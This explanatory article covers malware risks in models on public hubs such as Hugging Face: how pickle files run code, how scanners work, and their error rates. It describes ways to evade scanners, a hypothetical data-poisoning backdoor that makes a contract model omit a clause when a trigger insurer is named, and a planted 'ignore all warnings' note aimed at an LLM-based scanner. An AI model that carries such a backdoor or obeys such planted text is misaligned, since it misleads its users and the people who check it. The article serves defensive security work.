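# Testing and inspecting models on public hubs: what the platforms can and cannot verify

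## What a model hub hosts and what its checks look at

A model hub is a public website that stores machine-learning models and distributes them to anyone who wants a copy. Hugging Face runs the largest one; Kaggle and PyTorch Hub are others. Training a large model is expensive, so developers often take one that somebody else has trained and either run it as it is or adapt it to a new task.

Anyone with an account can upload a model, so people who download from a hub often run files made by strangers, and some kinds of model file can carry malicious code. Hugging Face runs uploads through scanners, which inspect model files and report whether they look dangerous, and it shows a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" beside each file. A label reflects only what the scanner inspected, and a model consists of more than the file that holds its learned numbers.

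Hugging Face hosts too many models to inspect by hand. In July 2026 it said it hosted more than 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications. The model figure probably lags behind the actual count. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a security researcher scanned every public model repository on the site and counted 3,273,389 on 26 November 2026.

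### A repository, file by file

A repository is the versioned folder that holds one model. Each recorded change is a commit, which has its own identifying code, or hash. Older versions stay available. The owner can add a new version at any time, so a check covers only the version it was run on.

Most of the folder's data is the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. In a repository built for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the weights are usually in a file called `model.safetensors`. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of their layout. Large models are split across several such files, with an index that lists which file holds each part. One example in Hugging Face's documentation splits about 16 gigabytes across four files, with the model's first layer in the first file and its last layer in the fourth.

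Files ending in `.bin`, `.pth` or `.ckpt` often hold weights in an older format, pickle. Pickle is Python's way of saving a program's objects to a file so that they can be rebuilt later, and a pickle file is a small program that runs when somebody loads it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, still found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

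Several smaller files accompany the weights. `config.json` specifies the model's structure, including the number of layers, the vocabulary size, and the dimensions of the parts. `generation_config.json` holds default settings for producing text, such as when to stop. Because the model works only on numbers, the tokenizer files describe how to cut text into numbered pieces. `tokenizer.json` contains the vocabulary, and `tokenizer_config.json` lists the special markers and the maximum input length. A model for images has a `preprocessor_config.json` instead of `tokenizer_config.json`.

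Models meant for conversation also include a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or in a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`. Some repositories also include Python files because Transformers does not yet support the model's design. Finally, the uploader writes a model card, the description that visitors see first, which covers the model's uses, limits and biases and often its test scores.

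People who run language models on their own computers often instead use GGUF, a format that packs most of this into one file. Düzgün describes the layout as a header, a table of metadata, a table of the weights, some padding, and then the weights. The chat template is one entry in the metadata.

### What one line of code sets off

A Transformers user can load a model with a single line, such as `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("google/gemma-7b")`, where the quoted text names a repository. The loading steps described in Hugging Face's *Loading models* determine which of the uploader's files can affect the user's machine.

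The library first fetches the configuration and uses it to choose a class, the Python code that defines the model's layers and the arithmetic inside each. For a supported design, this code is already on the user's computer as part of Transformers, so none of the uploader's code runs at this stage. The class then builds a skeleton of the right shape, which the basic procedure fills with random numbers. A newer method leaves the skeleton empty to avoid keeping two copies of a large model in memory.

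The library then loads the weights, using safetensors files if the repository has them. If the repository has only pickle files, the library must run the small programs inside them, within whatever limits the loader sets. It then puts the weights into the skeleton and places the model on the graphics processor or wherever else there is room.

A second line of the same form loads the tokenizer, as Hugging Face's *Quickstart* shows. In a conversation, the software then applies the chat template to the exchange before every reply. None of these steps uses the model card.

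To load a model with a custom architecture, the user must set `trust_remote_code=True`. The library then downloads Python files from the repository and runs them. Although Hugging Face scans for malware, it urges extra care here and advises users to specify a commit when loading the model. Otherwise, the library fetches the current version, whose code may have changed since the user last read it.

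### The checks that Hugging Face runs

The broadest check is an antivirus scan. Hugging Face's documentation page *Malware Scanning* says that the company runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, and that each commit triggers a scan. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes this as a search for known malware signatures, which are patterns from malware already catalogued.

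Hugging Face runs a separate scan on pickle files with a tool called PickleScan, which extracts a list of the outside functions the file would import, without running the file. The site shows this list next to the file and highlights suspicious entries. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis, and its *Pickle Scanning* warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof". The page also states that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, but this is out of date. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since extended it to detect dangerous code in common model formats. Two Cisco employees, quoted in GIXtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware*, wrote that Cisco would scan every public file uploaded to Hugging Face with the updated version.

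Secrets scanning protects the uploader. Developers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in their files by accident, and anyone who downloads the repository can then use them. Hugging Face (2024) announced that each time a user sends commits to the site (a push), it runs TruffleHog, a tool that searches for such credentials, on every new or modified file. TruffleHog also tests each credential against the service it belongs to, and the owner gets an email if it works. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* adds that a credential that fails the test may still work, since a network error can cause the failure, and that owners can turn off the emails.

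A notice does not remove the secret, and evidence from datasets suggests that many secrets stay up. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that Truffle Security, the company behind the tool, searched all public datasets on Hugging Face, 187 million files in total, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. That count excludes model repositories, so it gives no rate for models.

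Outside companies supply further scans. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks public repositories for exploits in pickle files, files from the Keras machine-learning library and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. When the scanner from JFrog, a software-security company, finds code in a model file, it parses the code and analyses what it would do. It does this because code inside weights is not always malicious and a tool that flags all of it raises many false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog. JFrog states that it scans all models on the site. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines, announced that its results also appear beside files on Hugging Face, with a link to the full report.

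Most of these scanners were still in place in 2026. In July, the documentation menu listed malware, pickle and secrets scanning, along with Protect AI and JFrog. Qin and colleagues confirm that Hugging Face uses PickleScan. VirusTotal is not in the menu, so the main evidence for its involvement is its own announcement.

A missing malware badge does not mean that a file passed the scan. According to Hugging Face, the scan may be in progress, waiting to start, or have ended in an error. The wait should last a few minutes at most. In the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, 10,125 files had extensions that suggested pickle, and 1,266 of those had no valid result from the pickle scan. The researchers tested these 1,266 files themselves, in part by loading them inside an isolated container, and found that 580 did not need pickle, so there was nothing for the pickle scan to report.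 Another 685 were pickle files, about 7% of all the pickle files in the study, and one file was inaccessible. A queue of a few minutes is unlikely to explain most of the 685, which suggests that their scans failed or never started.

Hugging Face demonstrates its safety labels with a harmless repository, *42-eicar-street*, by staff member mcpotato. A banner shows a count of three unsafe files. One is a 66-byte pickle file, and beneath its name the site lists the only function it would import, `eval`, which runs text as Python code. The same folder contains a short script that, judging by its commit message, builds the pickle file. The script is labeled "Safe", presumably because it doesn't harm the person who runs it. The newest commit has the message "leak token" and a "verified" badge, which confirms the commit's signature, not its contents.

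### Six claims that are easy to confuse

When people call a model on a hub "safe" or "verified" they may mean any of the following.

1. The weights file contains no malicious code. This is a statement about one file at one commit.
2. The weights are in a format that cannot run code. This concerns the type of file, whoever made it. Such a file can still carry malware as dead cargo: Düzgün found a Windows program stored behind the weights in GGUF files, where loaders never read.
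3. The accompanying files are safe, including the Python code, the configuration and the chat template.
4. The publisher is who they appear to be, and nobody has changed the files since they approved them. A copied description proves neither: The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an impostor that took over OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a hostile loading script.
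5. The test score on the model card is true, meaning that somebody obtained it with these weights, on that test, in the way described.
6. The model has no hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, activates it.

The scanners look for malicious code in the weights and, for file types they recognise, in the rest of the folder. Signed commits help verify the publisher, but Hugging Face notes that a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety. The test score and hidden behaviour depend on what the model computes when it runs, and neither Hugging Face nor its partners describe a malware scan that runs the model and studies its answers.

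Suppose that Alder, an invented company, uploads Heron, a model that summarises contracts, with its weights in a pickle file. The file is harmless and the scanners find nothing in it, but the pickle format can run code, so the next file under the same name could be malicious. Alder converts the weights to safetensors, which removes the risk posed by the format. In the same commit, an employee adds a Python file copied from a forum that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. Alder notices and deletes it, so everything in the folder is now harmless. An impostor then copies the folder to an account with almost the same name. People who download from that account get safe files, but they mistake the publisher for Alder, and the impostor can replace the files at any time.

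Alder begins to sign its commits in the original repository, so users can confirm who approved the files. The model card gives a score of 91% on a test of contract questions, but Alder measured that on a larger model that it never released. An outside laboratory repeats the test with the published weights and gets 78%, and Alder corrects the card. Months earlier, a contractor who prepared the training data had planted examples that taught Heron to leave out the liability clause whenever a contract names one particular insurer. The corrected score is accurate, but the test does not detect this backdoor because none of its questions name that insurer.

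## How a weights file can run code and how scanners look for it

A pickle file contains a list of instructions that Python carries out in order. A few of these instructions can call functions on the user's computer, including ones that delete files or open network connections. Ordinary model files use the same instructions to rebuild their weights, so a scanner has to separate harmful calls from routine ones. Most scanners check function names against a list. Others run the file in isolation or work out what each call would do.

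### The pickle machine

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the part of Python that carries out the instructions as a stack-based virtual machine, a small simulated processor that keeps its working values in a pile called the stack. An instruction can put a value on top of the stack or take values off it. When the machine reaches the instruction STOP, it returns the top value to Python as the loaded object.

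Plain data needs only simple instructions. In an example from Hugging Face, a file stores one sentence of text using five of them. The first two give the format version and the length of the data. The third puts the sentence on the stack, the fourth saves it in case a later part of the file uses it again, and the fifth is STOP.

A file that prints the word "hello" when somebody loads it needs five instructions.

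| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the function `print` from Python's built-in functions | `print` |
| UNICODE | Adds the text "hello" | `print`, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments with one member | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes both off the stack, calls `print` with the argument and adds the result | `None` |
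| STOP | Returns the top value to Python | empty |

The word appears on the screen when the fourth instruction runs. `print` returns the empty value `None`, and Python reports no error.

The file contains the name of `print` but none of its code. According to Hugging Face, a pickle file can only refer to functions that exist elsewhere, not define new ones. This limit is weak because a pickle file can contain any text, and Python's built-in functions `eval` and `exec` run text as code. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a file that uses `exec` to print a message and then rebuilds the data the recipient expected. Without the message, the recipient would notice nothing unusual. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about such files back to 2011.

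### Import, invoke, alter

Most pickle instructions only assemble numbers, text and lists. Qin and colleagues divide the sensitive ones into three groups: import, invoke and alter.

Import instructions fetch a function, class or other object from Python's libraries. GLOBAL reads the object's name directly from the file. STACK_GLOBAL takes the name from the stack, so a scanner must track what earlier instructions put there. Pickle also has extension instructions, which contain only a number that Python matches to a name in a table it keeps in memory. Earlier instructions in the same file can change that table, so a scanner can't tell from the number alone what the file will import. Importing a library can also run some of that library's code.

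Invoke instructions use the imported object. REDUCE calls a function, and NEWOBJ creates an object from a class. BUILD restores an object's saved state and may call one of the object's own methods to do so.

Alter instructions change existing objects, for example by adding an item to a list or replacing an entry in a table. They normally fill in parts of the model, but they can also change objects outside it, such as the table that the extension instructions use. Qin and colleagues describe attacks as a sequence in which the file imports something and then invokes or alters it.

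Loading a harmless model follows the same sequence. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, stores weights in blocks called tensors, each with a shape and a number type. PyTorch rebuilds each tensor by running one of its own functions, such as `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, on the stored numbers, so the file has to import and call that function.

Kellas and colleagues explain that the call comes from `__reduce__`, a method that a class can define to return a function and its arguments. When someone saves an object of that class, Python writes the function's name and arguments into the pickle file, and when someone loads the file, the pickle machine calls the function. An attacker uses the same mechanism to call a function of their choice.

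Ordinary models also call functions from many libraries. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered weights only as pickle files. In 219 of them, at least one file used a function that PyTorch's restricted loader does not accept by default. These files used 36 such functions in total, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

### Known malware and lists of names

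Signature-based antivirus software, such as ClamAV, can recognise known malware anywhere in a repository, but a malicious pickle file may match no known signature because it can consist of the name of an ordinary Python function and a line of newly written text.

Static scanners list a file's imports without running the file and check each one against a denylist of functions to flag, an allowlist of functions to accept, or both.

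ModelScan, a free tool from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist. Protect AI says in *ModelScan* that the tool reads a file byte by byte, as if it were text, searches for patterns of unsafe code, and ranks each finding from low to critical. Besides pickle files, it covers formats from the TensorFlow and Keras libraries. In one example, it finds operations in a model that read and write files, which an attacker could use to copy a user's cloud credentials. Protect AI advises users to ask the model's author about such findings, because data scientists sometimes embed code to make their work easier to reproduce. The tool also has separate result codes for a failed scan and for a folder with no supported files, so users can distinguish both from a clean result.

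A denylist can only catch the functions on it. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. To test this, the company uploaded a pickle file to Hugging Face that could replace the original model with one of the attacker's choice, fetched from the internet. The site's scanners did not flag it. JFrog (2025) describes a public model that was labelled "safe" but fetched a second, malicious model when loaded. The function that fetched it belongs to the Transformers library, so its name gives little reason for suspicion.

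Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. It flags every import that the list does not contain, whether or not anyone has seen an attack use it. The protection depends on what the company admits to the list. Trail of Bits accepts an import only if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code or cause other code to run.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
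- It cannot import further objects or obtain references to objects already in memory.
- It cannot start another round of deserialisation, even indirectly.

To find out which imports models need, Trail of Bits inspected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. A short list of imports covered most of the files. Fickling can also apply this list while a program loads a file, and it stops the loading at the first import that isn't on the list.

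The length of the allowlist greatly affects how many harmless files a scanner flags. When Qin and colleagues ran Fickling as a scanner, it flagged nearly every harmless model, which they attribute to a default allowlist that accepts only a few built-in items such as `set` and `bool`. Trail of Bits reports that very few harmless files are flagged with its own list. The two tests appear to have used different lists.

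PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, flags imports on its denylist as dangerous, passes those on its allowlist and treats all others as suspicious. The tool's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows its report on a demonstration model named `totally-harmless-model`. The report lists one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous import, `eval`, but not the text that `eval` would run.

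Many files fall between the two lists. Qin and colleagues found valid pickle-scan results on Hugging Face for 8,859 popular files. Of these, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 21 "unsafe" and 2,998, about a third, "caution". A user who sees "caution" has to find out what the import is for. Kellas and colleagues did this for a model from the flair library that finds names of people and places in English text. The model had more than a million downloads, and Hugging Face had highlighted some of its imports as suspicious. The researchers read through the file's operations, then checked the library's source code to confirm that a normal flair model would need those imports. The model was harmless, but few users would do that much work for every download.

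### Running the file in isolation

A dynamic scanner loads the file and records what happens. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli built such a tool in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024). The tool, which Qin and colleagues call ModelTracer, loads each model inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that protects the researchers' machines.

ModelTracer records the Python functions that run during loading and the system calls made along the way. System calls are requests from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. ModelTracer needs both records because machine-learning libraries do much of their work in compiled code that Python's own tracing cannot follow.

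The tool then searches the records for a few suspicious operations. `socket` and `connect` can open a network connection, `execve` starts a program, and `chmod` changes who may use a file. It also searches for `exec` and `eval`. One researcher examines every match by hand, and a more experienced one reviews the decision.

Casey and colleagues ran ModelTracer on 12,973 model files. It flagged 86, of which 14 were malicious. The other 72 were harmless. Their system calls matched the search terms, but the files only opened a socket on the local machine and closed it at once, probably to test the network software. Casey and colleagues conclude that a detector has to consider the purpose of a call as well as the call itself.

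Unlike a list of names, a trace of system calls shows when a file contacts another computer, even if the file disguised the import. But a trace covers only one run on one machine. Nine of the malicious files contained the same backdoor code, with one branch for Windows and another for other systems. ModelTracer records system calls on Linux, so its trace would not show the Windows branch.

Loading also requires the right software. In a separate experiment in the same study, model files failed to load mainly because libraries were missing or were the wrong version. The scanner also has to run hostile code to observe it. For this reason, Qin and colleagues consider ModelTracer unsafe to run on a user's own computer and left it out of their comparison.

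### Reading how a function is used

Context-aware scanners also avoid carrying out the dangerous operations, but they examine what a function receives and what happens to its result. JFrog says that its scanner first looks for embedded code, where many other tools stop, then extracts the code and decompiles it into readable Python. According to the company, the scanner next converts the code to a standard form so it can analyse how the code uses each function, and finally discards findings that turn out to be harmless.

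A Lambda layer in a Keras or TensorFlow model holds any Python function the programmer chooses, which the file stores in compiled form. Many models use one for legitimate reasons. JFrog reported in March 2025 that existing scanners marked any model with a Lambda layer as suspicious without examining the function inside. More than 28,000 models on Hugging Face had the "suspicious" label at the time, including widely used ones. One was a demonstration whose Lambda layer started the Windows calculator, which showed that it could run any command. Users could not tell this model from the legitimate ones by the label.

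Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, also checks more than a list of imports. According to the company's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), it unpacks nested archives, examines compressed data and follows the paths that execution could take through a file. This helps against attackers who hide code by compressing or encoding it. Guardian also looks for attacks that use functions from libraries already on the user's computer.

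### DITTO, step by step

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, combines a simulation of the pickle machine with a language model. It has four stages.

The first stage finds the pickle data. A PyTorch file is often an archive containing pickle data, and other libraries use their own packaging. A scanner that searches by its own rules may overlook data that the library would load. DITTO therefore starts the library's own loading function, such as `torch.load`, and lets it unpack the file. DITTO intercepts the data just before the library would pass it to the real pickle machine. It supports six loading functions and chooses one by the file's extension. An unusual extension can lead to the wrong choice, so users can name the function themselves.

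The second stage simulates the program. DITTO runs routine instructions, but when a sensitive instruction involves anything outside an allowlist, it creates a placeholder that records the operation and its inputs instead of running it. If a later instruction uses that placeholder, DITTO creates another one and records the connection. For the file that prints "hello", it would create one placeholder for the imported `print` and another for the result of calling it with that word, without printing anything.

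DITTO takes its allowlist from PyTorch's restricted loader. An import outside the list is a reason to examine the file further, but isn't enough on its own to call it malicious. DITTO also tracks changes to the table that the extension instructions use, so it can link an import made by number to an earlier change in the table.

Simulating a large model produces a long record, mostly of routine rebuilding, which DITTO shortens in its third stage. It starts from the calls, alterations and unresolved imports that need examination and traces back through all the operations that supplied their inputs, directly or indirectly. It drops everything outside these chains. In the researchers' tests, this reduced the average record from 2,995 recorded steps to 404. The longest record shrank from about 11.1 million tokens, the units in which language models process text, to about 196,000.

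Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a malicious model from Hugging Face whose full record has 258 states and takes up 42 kilobytes. DITTO drops the 256 states that play no part in the call to `eval`, leaving two that take up 8 kilobytes. One imports `eval`, and the other calls it on a string of code.

In the fourth stage, a language model judges the states that remain. By default, DITTO uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, an open model accessed through an online service. Under the prompt's criteria, a harmless file should call functions only to load the model's structure and weights, and any other action counts as malicious. The language model also receives a list of imports. For each one, it must describe the target and how the file uses it, and mark the intention as benign, malicious or uncertain. It then gives an overall verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious" with its reasons. In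 the example with `eval`, the verdict is "likely malicious" because the file runs code that the attacker supplied, not merely because it imports `eval`.

This last stage takes about 4.0 of the 4.2 seconds that DITTO needs for an average file. Reducing the record saves time and improves the verdicts. When the researchers skipped the reduction, false alarms among 959 harmless files rose from an average of seven to 50.

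The language model's verdict sometimes contradicts its reasoning. For one file from NVIDIA, its output described the operations as standard and reported no malicious behaviour, but gave the verdict "likely malicious". An attacker could also put text in the file to try to influence the verdict. Qin and colleagues tested this with a file that hid a malicious command among more than 800 harmless states and included a note to ignore all warnings. DITTO still detected the command, but they call the test preliminary, and more carefully designed text might succeed. The online service also receives part of the record, which matters for users who scan confidential models. DITTO provides the reduced record with each verdict, so users can check doubtful ones themselves.

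The allowlist leaves a smaller gap. DITTO drops operations that involve only allowlisted functions, so it would miss an attack that chained such functions together. Qin and colleagues know of such attacks elsewhere, but none that works with PyTorch's list.

### What counts as malicious: the case of getattr

The built-in Python function `getattr` takes an object and a name and returns the part of the object with that name. Many YOLO models, which locate objects in images, use it when they load. In one such file, JFrog found a call that retrieves `forward`, the function that performs the calculation, from `Detect`, the component that reports the objects in an image. An attacker can use `getattr` in the same way to retrieve a command-running function from Python's operating-system library. A list of imports shows the same `getattr` entry for the YOLO file and the attacker's file.

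In the study by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". The researchers inspected the files by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were YOLO models that needed `getattr`. Removing `getattr` from a scanner's denylist would let these models pass, but it would also let through an attack that relied on it. The function also fails the Trail of Bits conditions for an allowlist, because it reads an object's attributes.

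DITTO checks which object `getattr` is called on and which name it looks up. In a YOLO11 model, it found that `getattr` retrieved `forward` from a `Detect` component and that no later operation touched files, the network or other programs. In another model, `getattr` only looked up training settings, such as the choice of a linear schedule. DITTO classified both uses as harmless. These classifications still depend on the user's installed software, because the pickle file contains only the name `Detect` and Python loads the code from a library. DITTO's design assumes that this library is trustworthy.

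Scanner companies disagree about what to flag. JFrog calls the warning about the YOLO file a false alarm because the call does no harm. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Protect AI's rule is harder to evade, since an attacker gains nothing by disguising the code's purpose. But a warning under that rule means only that the file could run code. JFrog's warnings are more specific, if JFrog has analyzed the code correctly.

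Published counts probably differ largely because they use different definitions. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Its examples include stealing passwords and keys, collecting information about the user's system, and opening reverse shells, which let an attacker control the command line from another computer. The two studies also used different scanners at different times, so their rates are not comparable.

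A file that runs an unwanted command may not be meant to harm anyone. Casey and colleagues classed 14 files as malicious. Nine of them opened a connection that gave someone else control of the command line, three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a taunt. The researchers suspect that the people behind the milder files were trying out the technique.

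Language models can differ on what counts as malicious. When Qin and colleagues replaced DITTO's default model with GPT-4.1-nano, it passed 24 files from their malicious set as safe. These files were harmless demonstrations of an attack, such as a command that prints a message. The researchers counted all 24 as misses because the prompt defines any action beyond loading the model as malicious, and because an attacker could replace the message with a harmful command.

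## How often scanners are right

A scanner can flag a harmless file, which is a false positive, or pass a malicious one, which is a false negative. It can also fail to finish its analysis and give no verdict. Coverage is the share of files that get a verdict. Qin and colleagues compared three free scanners with their own tool, DITTO, and calculated both error rates only on the files that a scanner managed to read. A malicious file that crashes a scanner therefore lowers the scanner's coverage but does not count as a false negative, although the person who downloads the file gets no warning in either case.

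### Hugging Face's labels, checked by hand

Qin and colleagues' sample included 8,859 popular pickle-based files with a valid scan result on Hugging Face. Only 21 (0.2%) had the label "unsafe", the site's most serious warning, and the researchers judged all 21 harmless. The most popular of these files had about 600,000 downloads a month.

The researchers did not report a similar inspection of the "safe" and "caution" files, so readers can't tell from this study how many malicious files the labels miss. They did inspect the 685 pickle-based files that had no valid result, and found nothing malicious in those either. One of these files, from IBM's Granite series, had 2.6 million downloads a month.

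The researchers ran PickleScan on those 685 files themselves, and it returned a verdict on 98.4% of them. Hugging Face uses the same tool, so the missing labels probably result more from how the site runs its scans than from files that PickleScan cannot read.

### Three scanners on the same files

To compare ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, the researchers first assembled 715 files: the 685 without a valid label, the 21 marked "unsafe", and nine malicious files they made themselves. Seven of the nine had unusual packaging, and two tampered with the table that pickle's extension instructions rely on.

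The researchers then added 336 files from an earlier collection of Hugging Face models and known attacks. The combined set, called PickleBench, has 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Coverage, 715 files | False positives, 715 files | Coverage, PickleBench | False positives, PickleBench | False negatives, PickleBench | F1, PickleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
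| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |
| DITTO | – | – | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |

The table omits false negative rates for the smaller set because that set has too few malicious files, and none of the three older scanners could read the seven with unusual packaging.

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that falls as false alarms or misses increase. It equals twice the number of malicious files caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. ModelScan's rates correspond to 76 malicious files caught, 7 missed and about 37 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 152 ÷ (152 + 37 + 7), or 0.776.

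ModelScan has the lowest false-alarm rate of the three older tools, but it gave no verdict on about a fifth of PickleBench. In the smaller set, the only harmless files it flagged, among those it could read, were the 21 that Hugging Face had also marked "unsafe".

PickleScan flagged every malicious file it could read, mainly because it treats unfamiliar imports as suspicious. It flagged the two files that tampered with the extension table because of one unfamiliar import, without identifying the command they would run. This approach also led it to flag more than a quarter of the harmless files. Its 0% miss rate excludes the seven malicious files it could not read.

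With its short default allowlist, Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless files and 98.8% of the malicious ones, so a flag at that setting is almost useless for telling them apart.

*SafePickle* (2026), in which another research group proposes a scanner based on machine learning, also describes scanners that look mainly at imports as coarse tools that often label harmless models malicious.

### How much weight DITTO's figures can bear

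DITTO leads its rivals by a large margin, but its developers also built the benchmark. Of the 959 harmless files, 706 come from their own study of where existing scanners fail. These include the 21 "unsafe" files, all of which the three older scanners flagged. Without those 21, ModelScan's false positive rate on PickleBench would fall from 4.9% to about 2.2%, and its F1 would rise to about 0.87. DITTO would still lead, but by a smaller margin.

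The test includes only 92 malicious files. A scanner that misses 3.2% of malicious files would still catch all 92 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score cannot rule out a miss rate of about 3%. Even this estimate assumes that future malicious files will resemble those in the benchmark, and attackers have a strong incentive to make them different.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also open to dispute. The earlier collection listed one sentiment-analysis model as malicious, but Qin and colleagues read its instructions, ran it in isolation, found nothing harmful, and removed it from the malicious set.

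DITTO's results also depend heavily on the language model that gives the verdict. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO passed 24 demonstration files as safe, or 26% of the malicious set, but raised only three false alarms. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and the rest of the tool unchanged, it made no errors. Anyone who swaps the language model therefore needs to measure the error rates again.

With the default model, DITTO produced 20 false alarms across three runs. In seven of them, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. In the other 13, it lacked the information to rule out an attack and gave the cautious answer. A more consistent model would help with the seven, but probably not with all of the 13.

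Trail of Bits claims that its own scanner, Fickling, using a longer allowlist for machine-learning files, caught 100% of malicious files and correctly passed 99% of safe ones. The company took the safe files from public Hugging Face repositories and made the malicious ones by inserting hostile code into some of them. The 100% therefore applies only to the kinds of code that Trail of Bits thought to insert. The 99% probably also depends on how common a model's imports are, because the company built the allowlist from popular repositories.

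According to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*, JFrog says its scanner removes more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce on Hugging Face, and that it found 25 malicious models no other scanner there had identified. If the other scanners wrongly flagged 25.4% of harmless files, as PickleScan did, a 96% cut would leave a rate of about 1%. That would be close to the rates for DITTO and Fickling's longer list, but JFrog itself judged which alarms were false.

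### Why most alarms are false

If malicious files are rare enough, most of a scanner's alarms will be false, even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 pickle file in 10,000 is malicious.

If 1 in 10,000 files were malicious, a million files would include 100 malicious ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A scanner that caught every malicious file and had DITTO's false positive rate of 0.7% would raise 100 correct alarms and about 6,999 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 71 would be right. With PickleScan's false positive rate of 25.4%, it would raise about 253,975 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 2,541 would be right.

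The result depends heavily on the assumed share of malicious files, as the table shows for a scanner that misses nothing.

| Assumed share of malicious files | Correct alarms at 0.7% false positives | Correct alarms at 25.4% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 255 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 2,541 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 701 | 1 in 25,401 |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each flagged file and 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, finding one malicious file would take about 12 hours at the lower false positive rate and more than 420 hours at the higher one. Twelve hours of checking is tedious but possible for a security team. Few people would keep going for 420 hours, and most would probably start to ignore the warnings. These numbers also make it less surprising that all 21 of Hugging Face's "unsafe" labels turned out to be wrong.

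F1 scores hide this problem because they depend on the share of malicious files in the test. About 1 file in 11 in PickleBench is malicious. If DITTO kept the same error rates on a hub where 1 file in 10,000 was malicious, its F1 would drop from 0.966 to about 0.03.

A pass is far more likely to be correct than an alarm, mostly because nearly all files are harmless. If 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, as assumed earlier, and ModelScan has the same error rates as on PickleBench, about 1 in 113,000 of the files it passes would be malicious. The scan therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about 11, as long as attackers do not adapt their files to the scanner.

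### Earlier counts of malicious models

Nobody knows the true share of malicious files on Hugging Face. The best-known counts date from 2024, and their rates differ by a factor of about eight. *Models Are Codes* reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700. Casey and colleagues found 14 malicious files among 12,973, or about 1 in 930.

*Models Are Codes* counted models across the whole site, while Casey and colleagues counted individual files from the most downloaded repositories. Each count is limited to what its detector recognised. To look for misses, Casey and colleagues inspected a random sample of 383 models by hand, found nothing malicious, and concluded that their tool had missed none. The sample is too small to support this, because finding nothing in 383 is compatible with a true malicious share of up to about 0.8%, which would mean roughly 100 further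 malicious files in the full set.

The site has since grown and added scanners, so neither count gives today's rate. Both counts also combine harmless demonstrations with real attacks. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes some of the more serious cases, in which PyTorch files on Hugging Face downloaded and ran remote access trojans, which give an outsider control of the computer.

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face's own labels are an unreliable way to count malicious models, because the site marks some harmless models as dangerous and misses some malicious ones.

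### Gaps in the lists

In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs says denylists are basic tools that cannot keep up with changing threats.

PickleScan's maintainers have repeatedly had to close gaps in its denylist. *CVE-2025-71367* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a function that PickleScan failed to detect before version 0.0.34. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes another way to bypass the denylist, which version 1.0.4 fixed.

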